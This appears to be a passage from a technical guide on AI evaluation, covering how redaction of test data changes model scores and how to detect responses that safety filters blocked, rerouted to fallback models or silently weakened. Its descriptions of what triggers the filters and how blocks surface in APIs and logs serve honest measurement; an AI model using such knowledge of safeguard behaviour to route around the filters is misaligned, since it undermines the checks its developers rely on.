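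A language model can also make a different kind of mistake. Deidentify and Presidio replace only the pieces of text they mark, while Llama writes out the whole document again. It was instructed to leave everything else unchanged, but it might still drop or reword a sentence that contained no identifiers. Checking only the redaction labels would not reveal this, so an evaluator has to compare the full text before and after redaction.

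### Automatic measures of lost information

Having physicians read thousands of removals is expensive. In 2024 Pissarra and colleagues proposed automatic measures of how much clinical information survives redaction. One uses a model that predicts a note's ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diseases and other conditions. The model predicts codes from the original note and from the redacted one, and the score is the number of codes that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the original yields codes A, B and C and the redacted note yields A, B and D, the score is 2 / 4, or 0.5. A related measure compares how the model ranks the codes. Hiding a patient's name shouldn't change the diagnosis, so any change in the codes suggests that the tool removed medical information.

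This misses a lot because, as Aghakasiri and colleagues point out, a note can lose a test result, a procedure, or the patient's job and family history and still yield the same codes. They compared the first measure with sentences that people had labelled by hand. If the measure worked well, notes that kept more of their clinical content would score higher. On the letters the correlation was −0.34, so notes that kept more tended to score lower, and on MIMIC-III it was 0.04, which is almost no relationship.

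Their alternative, CIRE, aligns the original and redacted notes, splits them into 20-token pieces, and uses a Llama model to judge whether each pair differs in any clinically meaningful way. Its correlation with the human labels was 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on MIMIC-III. On the full set of letters, the code-based measure ranked ClinicalBERT with Presidio last of three tools, but CIRE ranked it first.

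CIRE is clearly the better of the two, but it isn't good enough to replace a manual check. On a set of hand-labelled letters, it missed between 29% and 46% of the altered passages, depending on the tool. On Llama's redaction of MIMIC-III notes, only 8 of its 72 alarms were correct. Its instructions also treat the dates of tests and the names of clinics as unimportant. That is reasonable for most medical purposes, but if a test includes a question about which of two scans came first, CIRE could report no loss from a redaction that made the question impossible to answer. Anyone adapting it should rewrite those instructions around the questions in the test.

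### Uneven errors across names

An average score can also hide differences between groups of people. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 16 sets of names. The sets varied by gender, how common the names were, the decade in which they were popular, and whether people with those names were mostly White, Black, Asian or Hispanic in American data. The researchers put names from each set into the same 100 templates based on real discharge notes, producing 16,000 notes. Because the surrounding text was the same, differences in the results had to come from the names.

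Overall recall ranged from 0.63 for spaCy, a popular language-processing library, to 0.97 for flair, a less well-known one. Most tools showed statistically significant gaps between groups. The gaps by gender were small, and those by race and name popularity were generally larger. On average, the tools recognized the rarest White names more often than Asian names that were more common.

Xiao and colleagues measured each gap as the average distance between a group's recall and the overall recall. For example, if four groups have recalls of 0.96, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90, and the overall recall is 0.94, the gap is 0.02, even though the worst-served group is 0.04 below the overall recall. The largest gap by race was 0.045, for a tool called NeuroNER. A user who saw only its overall recall of 0.94 would not have known that it missed many more Asian names than others.

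Some of the names that were hardest to detect were also ordinary words. The two full names with the lowest recall both began with "An", and "Cleveland" was also hard to detect. But double meanings don't fully explain the racial gaps. When the researchers repeated the test with White, Black and Asian first names that all had a second meaning, the gaps between those groups mostly persisted. They could not find enough Hispanic names with a second meaning to include that group.

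These gaps are in how often tools miss names, so they first harm the patients whose names stay in the file. They could also affect a test. If a tool hides most White patients' names but leaves many Asian patients' names visible, a study of whether a model treats the two groups differently would be comparing notes that mostly lack names with notes that often include them.

A tool can have small gaps because it removes a great deal from everyone. Philter, a rule-based tool, had almost no gap on any of the four dimensions, but its precision on names was 0.23. That low figure is partly an artefact, since Heider and Meystre note that Philter doesn't separate names from most other identifiers. Evaluators should still check what a tool deletes before choosing it for its small gaps.

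Training on more varied names helped. Xiao and colleagues retrained NeuroNER on clinical notes filled with names from all 16 sets and tested it on names it had not seen. Its recall rose from 0.95 to 0.98, and its racial gap fell from 0.044 to 0.019. When they retrained it on the same kind of notes with only the most popular names, its recall fell to 0.87.

### A check before use

Evaluators can check a tool in a few days if they have people allowed to read the original records. They should start with a random sample of the documents the test will use, including the long ones and the bad scans. Two people should mark the identifiers independently and settle their disagreements. When Aghakasiri and colleagues reviewed 500 of Llama's supposed mistakes on the letters, 23 were identifiers that the human labellers had missed.

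The same people should then mark the details that the test questions depend on. Ordinary de-identification scores leave out this step. In the product launch email described earlier, they would mark the launch date. They should do this before they see the tool's output, so that they aren't tempted to dismiss whatever it removed as unimportant.

A redaction tool with higher precision can still spoil more test questions. Suppose a sample contains 400 details that the answers depend on, one per question. Tool A wrongly removes 200 harmless tokens, including 2 of those details, while tool B wrongly removes 100, including 12 of them. If the tools catch the same number of identifiers, B has the higher precision, but it spoils 3% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for A. That 3% could be larger than the difference between the models in the test.

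If some details matter more than others, evaluators can give each a weight, perhaps 1 for an answer and 0.2 for useful background, and divide the total weight of the details the tool removed by the total weight of all the details. The weights depend on judgement, so a report should also give the raw counts. It should also account for sample size, because a tool that removes none of 300 needed details could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

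Most samples contain too little data for results by subgroup. A hospital with only a dozen notes from Vietnamese patients can't learn much from those notes alone, but it can use the method of Xiao and colleagues, putting different groups' names into the same documents and running the tool on each version. Evaluators should count both the names missed and the harmless words removed in each version. They should also compare departments and document types, since a tool may do well on typed letters and badly on handwritten ones.

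If the tool removes too much, changing its settings may be enough. When Aghakasiri and colleagues limited Presidio to selected kinds of identifier, its mistaken removals from MIMIC-III fell by 90%, from 216,510 to 21,988. But it also missed more identifiers, 34,674 instead of 28,252, so whoever is responsible for the patients' privacy has to approve such a change before anyone uses the redacted records.

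## Measuring how redaction changes results

A redaction tool can remove needed details without changing a test's result, because a model can often work out the answer from the remaining text. The direct way to check whether redaction changes the result is to run the same task on the original and redacted text and compare the scores. Researchers have done this since at least 2012, mostly with hospital records, and most have found little harm.

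However, many of these studies redacted only the training text and then tested the model on ordinary notes. Redacting the test items or the answer key is a different experiment. During training, a model can learn from one note what redaction removed from another, but when a test question loses its key fact, the model has no other note to get it from. People who evaluate a finished language model usually redact the test items, so they can take only partial reassurance from studies of redacted training text.

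### Training on redacted text

The largest training experiment used 17.9 gigabytes of Swedish hospital records. Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, started with a general Swedish version of BERT, an early and fairly small language model. They trained one copy on records with realistic substitutes for the identifiers. They trained another on records without the sentences that contained identifiers, which removed 49.7 million of 364.4 million sentences. A third model, from an earlier study, had been trained on the original records. Each model was then trained and tested on six tasks using unaltered notes. The scores below are F1.

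| Task | General model | Original records | Substitutes | Sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Find identifiers | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Find clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Judge how certain a diagnosis is | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Find diagnoses and judge their certainty | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
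| Recognize side effects of drugs | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

Training on hospital records improved every score, and redaction took away very little of the improvement. The largest loss was 0.012, for a model trained with sentences deleted and tested on finding identifiers, which it had rarely seen in training. About 15% of the "locations" the redaction tool found were something else, as were just over half of the "ages". These errors apparently did little harm because the models had so much text to learn from.

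Smaller studies that redacted the labelled examples for a specific task reached similar conclusions. Vakili and Dalianis, in *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification*, replaced identifying details in three Swedish datasets with substitutes and found no significant loss of performance on any of them. Obeid and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of classifier to detect altered mental status from clinical notes. According to Vakili and colleagues, none of them did significantly worse with redacted notes.

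*Clinical Text Anonymization, its Influence on Downstream NLP Tasks* (Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller, 2023) compares ordinary redaction with more drastic changes. The researchers altered the training notes for six English datasets in seven ways and tested the resulting models on unaltered notes. Replacing identifiers with "XXXX" changed the scores by −1.2% to +1.6%. The notes already contained invented names, so the experiment measured the effect of masking invented names.

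Masking every number lowered performance by 5.1% on a task that involved finding drug doses and strengths, but by no more than 0.6% on the other five. Replacing all the ordinary words with synonyms lowered performance by 8% to 22%. Merging the notes of four patients into one document reduced it by 7% to 37% on the four tasks where the researchers tried this.

The changes that did little damage also gave little protection against an attacker who already had a copy of a patient's original note. The researchers altered 3,500 hospital texts and matched each one to the original with the most words in common. The match was correct every time for every technique except merging, where combining four notes reduced the success rate to 28%. Most attackers would not have the original, but the experiment shows that a text can still be easy to recognize after its names are removed.

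### How strictly to redact, and what to put in the gap

Berg, Henriksson and Dalianis (2020), in *The Impact of De-identification on Downstream Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, varied both how much a tool removed and what replaced it. They adjusted the tool to do as well as possible on five versions of the F-beta score, the general formula behind F1 and F2:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

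A higher β puts more weight on recall (R) and less on precision (P). At β = 40, precision has almost no effect on the score. The strictest setting scores 0.995 on F40 even though seven of every eight removals are mistakes, while the balanced setting scores 0.928 with hardly any mistaken removals.

The tool gave each word a probability of being harmless. In the balanced setting, it could override a "harmless" label only when that probability was below 0.75. The strictest setting raised the threshold to 0.99999, so the tool could remove a word even if it rated that word 99.99% likely to be harmless.

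The team tuned the tool on Swedish records containing nearly 200,000 tokens, about 3% of them identifiers. The last two columns below apply the tool's precision and recall to a set of exactly 200,000 tokens with 6,000 identifiers.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | Identifiers missed | Harmless tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (balanced) | 96.1% | 92.8% | 431 | 230 |
| F4 | 77.8% | 97.6% | 147 | 1,670 |
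| F10 | 45.0% | 99.5% | 28 | 7,300 |
| F20 | 26.5% | 99.7% | 17 | 16,600 |
| F40 (strictest) | 12.7% | 99.9% | 4 | 41,100 |

The strictest setting catches about 430 more identifiers than the balanced one but wrongly removes about 41,000 more tokens, or a fifth of all the harmless text. The first step up in strictness, from F1 to F4, removes about five more harmless tokens for each extra identifier caught. Later steps remove many more, and moving from F10 to F40 removes more than a thousand.

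Berg and colleagues combined these settings with four concealment strategies. Their example is the sentence "Eva slept."

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Realistic substitute | Mary slept. |
| Category label | <First Name> slept. |
| Mask | XXXX slept. |
| Deletion | The whole sentence disappears |

They used the redacted notes to train a simple program to find drugs, disorders, body parts and findings (such as symptoms) in three collections of Swedish notes. Substitutes did the least damage. Labels and masks did slightly more, and barely differed from each other. With all three, the F1, F4 and F10 settings gave similar results, so a hospital could use a stricter setting and miss far fewer identifiers with little loss of performance on this task. Deleting sentences did much more damage, and the losses grew quickly as the tool became stricter.

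The program's F1 score fell by an average of 3.9% for drugs, 3.0% for disorders, 1.7% for body parts and 1.4% for findings across all settings and strategies. The loss for drugs reached 9.1% in the worst case. The tool also mistook drug names for identifiers more often than any other terms. The balanced setting affected 1% of all clinical terms, but the strictest affected about a third.

Deleting whole sentences did so much damage because identifiers and medical facts often appear in the same sentence. In the balanced setting, 67% of the sentences with an age also mentioned a disorder, as in "82 year old man with Alzheimers". Deleting these sentences removed the diagnosis along with the age, which replacing only the age with a label would have avoided.

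This differs from the result of Vakili and colleagues, who deleted 14% of their sentences with almost no effect. They still had hundreds of millions of sentences of raw text, and they didn't redact the labelled notes for the six tasks. Berg and colleagues deleted labelled examples from collections of only a few thousand. A test set is usually closer in size to those collections, and deleting a sentence from a test item may remove the only mention of its answer.

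The advantage of substitutes may be smaller than it looks. The tool most often erred by labeling harmless text as the name of a hospital or clinic. The substitution program left some words in such names unchanged, including "hospital" and "clinic", so it kept some words that a mask or label would have hidden. Berg and colleagues suggest this may be one reason substitutes did so well in the strictest settings.

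### Diseases named after people

An eponym is a term derived from a person's name, such as Parkinson's disease or the Apgar score for newborn babies. Redaction tools can easily mistake one for a patient's name. Meystre and colleagues (2014) measured this by comparing the text before and after redaction, without running a task on it. Berg and colleagues report that the tools in that study misread only 0.81% of clinical terms as identifiers, but between 10% and 49% of eponyms. *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (2022), an earlier version of the seven-technique study, cites the same work as finding that redaction changed between 1.2% and 3% of clinical concepts.

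An average like this can hide a large loss in one category. Suppose a test contains 1,000 medical terms, 20 of them eponyms, and a tool removes 8 eponyms and 2 other terms. That is 1% of all the terms but 40% of the eponyms. A general medical test might hardly change, but a test about Parkinson's, Alzheimer's and Huntington's diseases could become useless.

Berg and colleagues found only 57 mentions of eponyms in their three collections, too few to draw conclusions from, so they gathered 100 sentences for each of the 12 most common eponyms in a much larger set of records. Even in the balanced setting, the tool classified Sjögren, von Willebrand and Graves as surnames regardless of context. In the strictest setting, it labelled 75% of all the eponyms as first or last names. It did better on eponyms from its training data, such as Parkinson, and worst on ones resembling common Swedish surnames.

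Vakili, Hullmann and colleagues (2024) found in *When Is a Name Sensitive?* that recent tools based on transformers, the design behind today's language models, distinguish eponyms from names more accurately than earlier tools did.

A list of terms that the filter must not redact also helps. *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada* describes a tool that came with a list of about 25 eponyms. The researchers added 600 more, which a family physician had picked as the most common of over 6,000. They also had to protect codes such as "G2P1A1", a summary of a woman's pregnancies that looks like a Canadian postal code. An evaluator can build a similar list from the terms in the test questions and answers. Because a patient may be named Parkinson, the list should include "Parkinson's disease" rather than "Parkinson" alone.

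### Testing on redacted records

*Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* (Deleger, Molnar and colleagues, 2012) is the early study closest to a test on redacted items. It used 1,655 notes from a children's hospital in Cincinnati in which people had marked the drug names. The researchers trained and tested a program to find those names in the original notes, then retrained and retested it on each of six redacted versions. Its F1 score was 92.64 on the original notes and between 92.53 and 92.83 on the redacted versions. Four of the six redacted versions gave slightly higher scores than the original, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

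Other tests may not give the same result, for three reasons. The program was trained on notes with the same asterisks or fake details as the test notes, whereas an already trained language model may never have seen a particular placeholder. The redaction tools were also accurate, with precision of about 93% to 95%. Most importantly, patient names and visit dates are little help in identifying which drugs a note mentions.

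The tools' mistakes might have mattered more for other questions. The better tool often marked pain scores such as "2/10" as dates, and it mistook "Sheehy" in "Sheehy tube", a medical device, for a person's name. Removing pain scores could ruin a test about pain, though it would not harm one about drugs.

A harder test of what redaction does is to train classifiers on original text and test them on redacted text. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) did this in *Redakto* to evaluate their own redaction tool. In one task, the classifiers classified court documents by whether a country had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The documents averaged about 2,000 tokens and 86 identifiers.

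| Test documents | XLM-RoBERTa | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Category labels | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random strings | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Generic mask | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

No score fell by more than 0.03 after redaction. The gap between scores on original and redacted documents stayed about the same in documents with many identifiers, although all scores fell as documents became longer and more complicated. Losses were also limited on a second task, classifying what doctors were trying to do in conversations with patients.

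In both tasks, the right answer is a category that depends on the whole text. Whether a state mistreated a prisoner doesn't usually depend on the prisoner's name. The results are fairly good evidence that tests of this kind can still work on redacted text, but that evidence doesn't extend to questions such as "Who signed the order, and when?"

### Language models and redacted prompts

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how redaction changes language models' results. The researchers gave five models 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks, in original and redacted form. Their tool replaced each redacted detail with a numbered label, so that "London" became "<LOC>-1" throughout a question and "Berlin" became "<LOC>-2". Before scoring, a program changed any labels in the response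 back to the original words. The table shows three of the models' scores on six of the benchmarks, before and after redaction.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answers from supplied documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional questions) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
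| ARC (school science) | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| MUSR (reasoning in several steps) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

The number of redacted details did not predict how far scores fell. RGB averaged 79 redacted details per item and MUSR 67, yet RGB scores collapsed while MUSR scores barely changed. MedQA had fewer than three per item and still lost several points. A likely explanation is that a reader can follow a MUSR story when numbered labels replace the people and places, whereas RGB often asks for the kind of fact that the labels hide. Some of RGB's drop could also come from responses that did not repeat the labels exactly, because the program could not change those labels back to the original details. The study doesn't separate these causes.

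Redaction also changed the models' ranking. On the original RGB questions, Qwen came first, GPT-4o mini second and Google's Gemma-2-27B fourth, with 29 points between the best and worst of the five models. On the redacted questions, Gemma came first and GPT-4o mini fourth, and the range shrank to 8 points. With 500 questions, many of the remaining gaps could be due to chance. A team that had only the redacted test might reasonably conclude that the models were about equally good.

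Deußer and colleagues conclude that redaction lowers scores more for more capable models, but their figures only weakly support the idea that better models depend more on names. Qwen lost an average of 6.9 points across the benchmarks, while Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost 2.3. But Teuken had fewer points to lose, and scored zero on one benchmark with or without redaction. As a share of each model's original average, the losses were much closer: about 11% for GPT-4o mini, 10% for Qwen, 9% for Llama and Gemma, and 8% for Teuken. For each model, more than half of the lost points came from one benchmark, RGB.

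Many of the losses came from removing text that wasn't personal. In a question about solar eclipses, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered location placeholders, and the model chose the wrong answer. In another question, the model had to say what happened to the euro when its price rose from $1.36 to $1.40. The tool hid both prices, which made the question impossible to answer. A more precise tool would probably have done much less damage, so the study measures the combined effect of the placeholders and this tool's mistakes.

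TruthfulQA scores rose for four of the five models. The researchers suggest that hiding names stops a model from recalling false claims it associates with them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would mean that redaction made the questions easier. A higher score on a redacted truthfulness test therefore doesn't show that a model is more truthful in ordinary use.

The MedQA figures call for caution because the scoring may have errors unrelated to redaction. In one published example, the reference answer is C, yet the model gets full marks for choosing A after the tool has hidden the other three options. The smallest model in the table also beats the largest on this benchmark, which is unusual.

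### Labels that keep people apart

The same study compared concealment strategies on three benchmarks, using only GPT-4o mini. On MUSR, the model scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with plain category labels, and 0.52 when one generic marker replaced every concealed term. Numbers help because "<PERSON>-1 saw <PERSON>-2 leave" keeps two people apart, while "[PERSON] saw [PERSON] leave" doesn't show which person is which. Random strings and partly hidden words such as "Lo\*\*\*\*" did about as well as numbered labels or slightly worse, though partial hiding did badly on RGB.

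Berg and colleagues found almost no difference between labels and masks, but their program only had to recognize medical terms, not keep track of who did what. Part of the gap on MUSR may also come from scoring, because a program can't turn a generic marker back into a particular name. The score for the original MUSR questions is 0.70 in one part of the paper and 0.73 in another. Differences of a few points therefore mean little here, but differences of 12 or 18 points are probably real.

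The researchers tried adding a short or a long note telling the model that the prompt was anonymized and that some context might be missing. Neither note made a consistent difference. This isn't surprising if the problem is missing information, though newer models might respond differently.

### Keeping the reference answers intact

Deleger and colleagues compared the program's output with the original answer key of drug names. If the redaction tool had wrongly removed "aspirin", they counted it as a drug that the program had missed. Redacting the answer key too would have hidden this loss. Suppose the notes contain 100 drug names, the tool removes 5, and the program finds 90 of the other 95. Its recall is 90% against the original key. Removing the 5 names from the key as well would raise recall to 90 out of 95, or 94.7%.

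An unredacted answer key can cause the opposite problem. A model that correctly answers "<LOC>-1" gets no credit if the key has "London". Changing the labels back before scoring, as Deußer and colleagues did, fixes this when each label stands for only one thing. It doesn't help when a model invents a label. When one model was asked which country in "<LOC>-4" had the most Nobel laureates in science, it replied "<COUNTRY NAME>", which matched nothing in the program's list.

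Evaluators need to keep a secure copy of the original answers and a list linking each placeholder to what it replaced. The list can identify people, so it needs the same protection as the original records. If the grader is a model run by an outside company, a program on the evaluator's own computers can first redact the scored text and the answer key in the same way. Numbered labels are safer than generic ones, which would make a wrong date match the right one.

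### Placeholders already in the data

Some test sets already contain redactions when evaluators receive them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records. To protect patients, MIMIC-IV's creators shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount. The benchmark's discharge summaries and radiology reports contain no names or explicit dates. The researchers did not systematically check the content themselves, which they list as a limitation.

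If all of a patient's dates are shifted by the same amount, the time between events stays correct, so a model can still work out how long the patient spent in hospital. But it can't tell whether the patient fell ill during a particular epidemic, or which treatment guidelines applied at the time. It may also struggle to match an undated report to a dated laboratory result. Questions about these things may be impossible to answer from the benchmark's records, and a person who tried would soon notice.

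Evaluators who build tests from chat logs, such as the public LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset, should search them for placeholders too, including bracketed labels, runs of X's or asterisks, and numbered names. It helps to score items with placeholders separately from the rest, but a low score doesn't prove that the placeholders caused it, since messages that mention people may differ in other ways. When the original text isn't available, evaluators can replace the placeholders with plausible invented details and run the items again to see whether the placeholders themselves lower the score.

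The evidence is thinnest for the systems that people now test most. The five language models that Deußer and colleagues used date from 2024, and their benchmarks were mostly short questions. Neither they nor the clinical researchers redacted the output of tools, which an AI agent receives when it searches a database or runs a program. An agent that sees "[ID]" in place of an order number can't use that number in its next step, so one redaction might make the whole task fail. How often this happens is unknown. *Redacting Personal Data* (November 2026), which compares ways to redact text before it reaches a language model, left the effect of placeholders on the model's output to future work.

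### The privacy cost of keeping more text

Evaluators who see large losses may want to redact less, but this can expose real people. In the worked example above, Berg and colleagues' balanced setting would leave 431 of 6,000 identifiers in the text. Even careful redaction may leave a patient identifiable, since an unusual combination of diseases can reveal who they are after their name is removed. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text anonymization, measured how often people could still be identified after a language model redacted a text. On a sample of 50 texts, listing every type of identifier in the model's instructions cut the rate to 14% for simple, explicit identifiers. It made only a marginal difference for harder ones and for details that identified people indirectly.

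Realistic substitutes offer some protection when a redaction tool misses a real detail. Vakili and Dalianis give the example of a tool that overlooks the surname "Modig". A reader would know the name is real if labels had replaced all the others, but it would look invented if the others had been replaced with made-up names. Carrell and colleagues (2019) tested this protection by training a program to pick out the real details among the fake ones. According to Vakili and colleagues, the program did significantly better than guessing but made many errors, both missing real details and flagging fake ones as real.

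*SurrogateShield* (2026) introduces a tool that replaces details in messages with substitutes, and reports that when Claude was asked to recover the original details from the altered messages, it recovered none in 100 attempts. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and run by the tool's own developers, and it tested only the details the tool had replaced, not those it had missed.

Substitutes also hide the tool's mistakes from the evaluator. In another of Vakili and Dalianis's examples, the tool mistook "tibia", the shin bone, for a location. A reader can guess what happened from a location label where a bone should be, but a place name there is more confusing. Clinical staff who reviewed redacted records strongly preferred labels for this reason. In a test, a substitute can be worse than a gap, because if the tool changes a date in a document but not in the answer key, a model that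 reads the document correctly gets the question wrong.

The quality of the substitutes also matters. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, had a small language model invent substitute names, addresses and dates. These sounded natural but varied little, which made them less useful for training a program to recognize names. In an AI evaluation, substitutes like these might give several people in one document the same name.

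Evaluators can get most of the benefits of both strategies by using numbered labels while they check the tool's mistakes and consistent substitutes in the final test. The substitutes should keep whatever the questions depend on, such as the order of dates or which people are related. If no substitute can do that without revealing someone's identity, it is better to drop the question or run that part of the test inside the hospital on the original records.

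## Finding responses that were blocked, rerouted or degraded

Redaction usually leaves marks in a text that an evaluator can search for. But a safety filter acts while the test is running, and its traces depend on the provider, the product and the settings. The table lists the possibilities from most to least visible.

| What comes back | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A block with a reason | Claude Fable 5 through the API | The stop reason and the filter category |
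| An answer that names its fallback model | Fable 5 through the API with fallback on | The model field and the list of attempts |
| An answer whose fallback appears only in a log | Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in June 2026 | The session log |
| An empty reply | Some Gemini replies | The finish reason and token counts, then a second run |
| A weakened answer | Fable 5's original safeguard on AI development | Nothing in the response shows it |

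An empty reply can have several causes. The gpt-oss models' refusals mostly arrive empty, as described earlier, but so do some technical failures. In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a user describes replies with a normal finish reason and about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, but no answer. Nothing in that report points to a filter. Google's filters can block either the prompt or the response, though, and Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* treats these as separate cases, so an evaluator should record which one occurred.

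### Fable 5 in the apps, the API and Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app shows a notice after a fallback and labels the response with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Someone reading along will notice the switch, but it can ruin a test in which an evaluator pastes 20 questions into one conversation. If a filter blocks the third question, Opus answers it and the next 17.

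Evaluators who use the apps should start a new conversation for each item and save the label on every response. They should also record whether automatic switching was on, because a block pauses the conversation when switching is off. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and attached files, so the text that triggered a block may not be in the question.

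Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists five filter categories for API blocks: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and general harms. Because the category may be missing, evaluators should use the stop reason to detect a block and the category only to help explain it.

A test's instructions can trigger the reasoning-extraction filter. Evaluators often ask models to write out their reasoning before answering, and Anthropic warns that asking for a scratchpad section or a reasoning field in the output can cause a block. A harmless arithmetic test could lose items this way. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises changing the prompt. An evaluator comparing models should make the same change for all of them, not just the one that was blocked.

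With fallback on, the response includes the name of the model that produced it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. But for about an hour after a fallback, the API can send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns have no marker, because no filter blocked them. The API identifies a conversation by its opening content, so repeated attempts at an identical item might also skip Fable. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the field usage.iterations, which lists each attempt behind a response and the model that made it.

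Streaming, which means receiving the answer piece by piece, affects both the log and the answer. The opening message of a stream can name Fable even though Opus finishes the response. Opus continues from Fable's partial text only when streaming is on. Otherwise, the API drops that text and Opus starts from scratch. With or without streaming, the API returns the block if the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, so a busy test run can record more blocks than a quiet one with the same settings. Batch runs can't use the API's built-in fallback.

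According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code in June recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Anthropic's *Model configuration* now describes a notice of the switch in the main transcript. For unattended runs with JSON output, the modelUsage field shows which model ran. Evaluators should save this field along with the full session log, the version of Claude Code and the setting for automatic switching.

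The first request of a Claude Code session includes the project's instruction file and git status. If the repository contains biology or security material, that request can trigger a fallback before work on the task begins, and the session then stays on the fallback model. For biology, the fallback model is now Opus 5, which has its own biology filter and no fallback. So a single task can include some work by Fable, some by Opus 5, and then a block.

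Claude Code can also make a block look like a technical failure. It sometimes hands part of a task to a subagent, a separate model session with its own instructions. If the user has asked to approve each model switch, a blocked subagent fails with the message "Agent terminated early due to an API error", followed by the refusal message. A script that sorts failures by the first words of the message would misclassify this block as an API error.

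### How a block reaches the grader

Anthropic's API reports a block as a success (status code 200), so a harness that checks only for errors will treat a blocked response like any other. If the filter acts before the model has written anything, the response's content is an empty list. The harness may turn this list into an empty string and pass it to the grader, which marks it wrong.

Other graders can make different mistakes. A grader that checks whether a response avoids dangerous advice might pass an empty string. If a filter cuts off an answer partway, a program that looks for a letter from A to D might find one in the partial text, although Anthropic tells developers to discard such text.

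One solution is to turn the block back into an error. In September, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) announced in *llm-anthropic 0.28* that this programming library now raises a dedicated exception when Claude refuses. Anthropic advises developers to count blocks and fallback answers separately. If fallback is on and blocks outnumber fallback answers, some requests are probably not reaching the fallback model.

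Checking the stop reason may miss some blocks and refusals. The model's own refusals can have the same stop reason as blocks, but one part of Anthropic's documentation lists them as ordinary text. Anthropic also says that some input and copyright checks return a 400 error. Evaluators should therefore also check error codes and the text of responses.

### Gemini Pro's missing answers in 2023

Evaluators had to deal with filters well before Fable. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, December 2023) compared Google's new Gemini Pro with two OpenAI models and the open model Mixtral. One of the tests was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google's API returned an answer to more than 95% of the questions in most subjects, but to only 85% in moral scenarios and 28% in human sexuality. The researchers counted blocked questions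 as wrong, so Gemini Pro could not score above 28% in human sexuality even if every answer it returned was correct.

Some other blocks were harder to predict. On reasoning tests, the filter blocked 68.4% of the questions about formal fallacies, which ask whether an argument is valid. On a test of translation from English into 20 languages, Gemini often returned a block for about half of the languages. It scored 0.01 out of 100 for Tamil, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.52. Without the record of blocks, a reader would probably conclude that Gemini could not write Tamil.

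The blocks also depended on the prompt. Gemini scored 37.32 on translation into Hausa with no examples in the prompt, but 5.32 on the same sentences with five examples. Akter and colleagues attribute the drop to blocked responses and suggest that the blocks occurred when the model was less confident. The OpenAI models also did worse on the blocked sentences, which fits this explanation but doesn't show what triggered the filter.

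Akter and colleagues could count blocked responses because Google's API returned an explicit error. But a default rule in their test code could have hidden some of them. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on MMLU and the code found no answer in the response, it filled in "C", a rule they took from existing code. They say they counted blocked responses as wrong, but a harness that applied this rule to empty responses would still score a fully blocked model at about 25%.

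Evaluators can calculate the share of items answered for each subject, language and prompt version, and read the raw responses wherever that share drops or the score is close to zero.

### What evaluation frameworks record

UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, handles blocks from Claude models. Inspect logs the stop reason as "content_filter" and saves the category, but by default it still scores the item like any other. According to the documentation, a blocked item typically gets zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

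The fail_on_refusal option makes a blocked item fail with an error. Used alone, it stops the whole evaluation at the first block, so most evaluators will also need the setting that lets a run continue after errors. The option also covers model graders unless the evaluator exempts them, which is useful because a blocked grader can distort a score as easily as a blocked model can.

Inspect can also retry a blocked step before giving up. One of its built-in agents retries three times by default, while another doesn't retry at all. The choice of agent can therefore change how many items the same model appears to answer.

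If a fallback model answers, Inspect records both models and counts the fallbacks for each item. UK AISI says that the API does not report the filter category for these responses, but Anthropic's current documentation shows it in the marker between the two models. The API may have changed since UK AISI wrote its page. An evaluator who saves the raw response will have the category if the API reports it.

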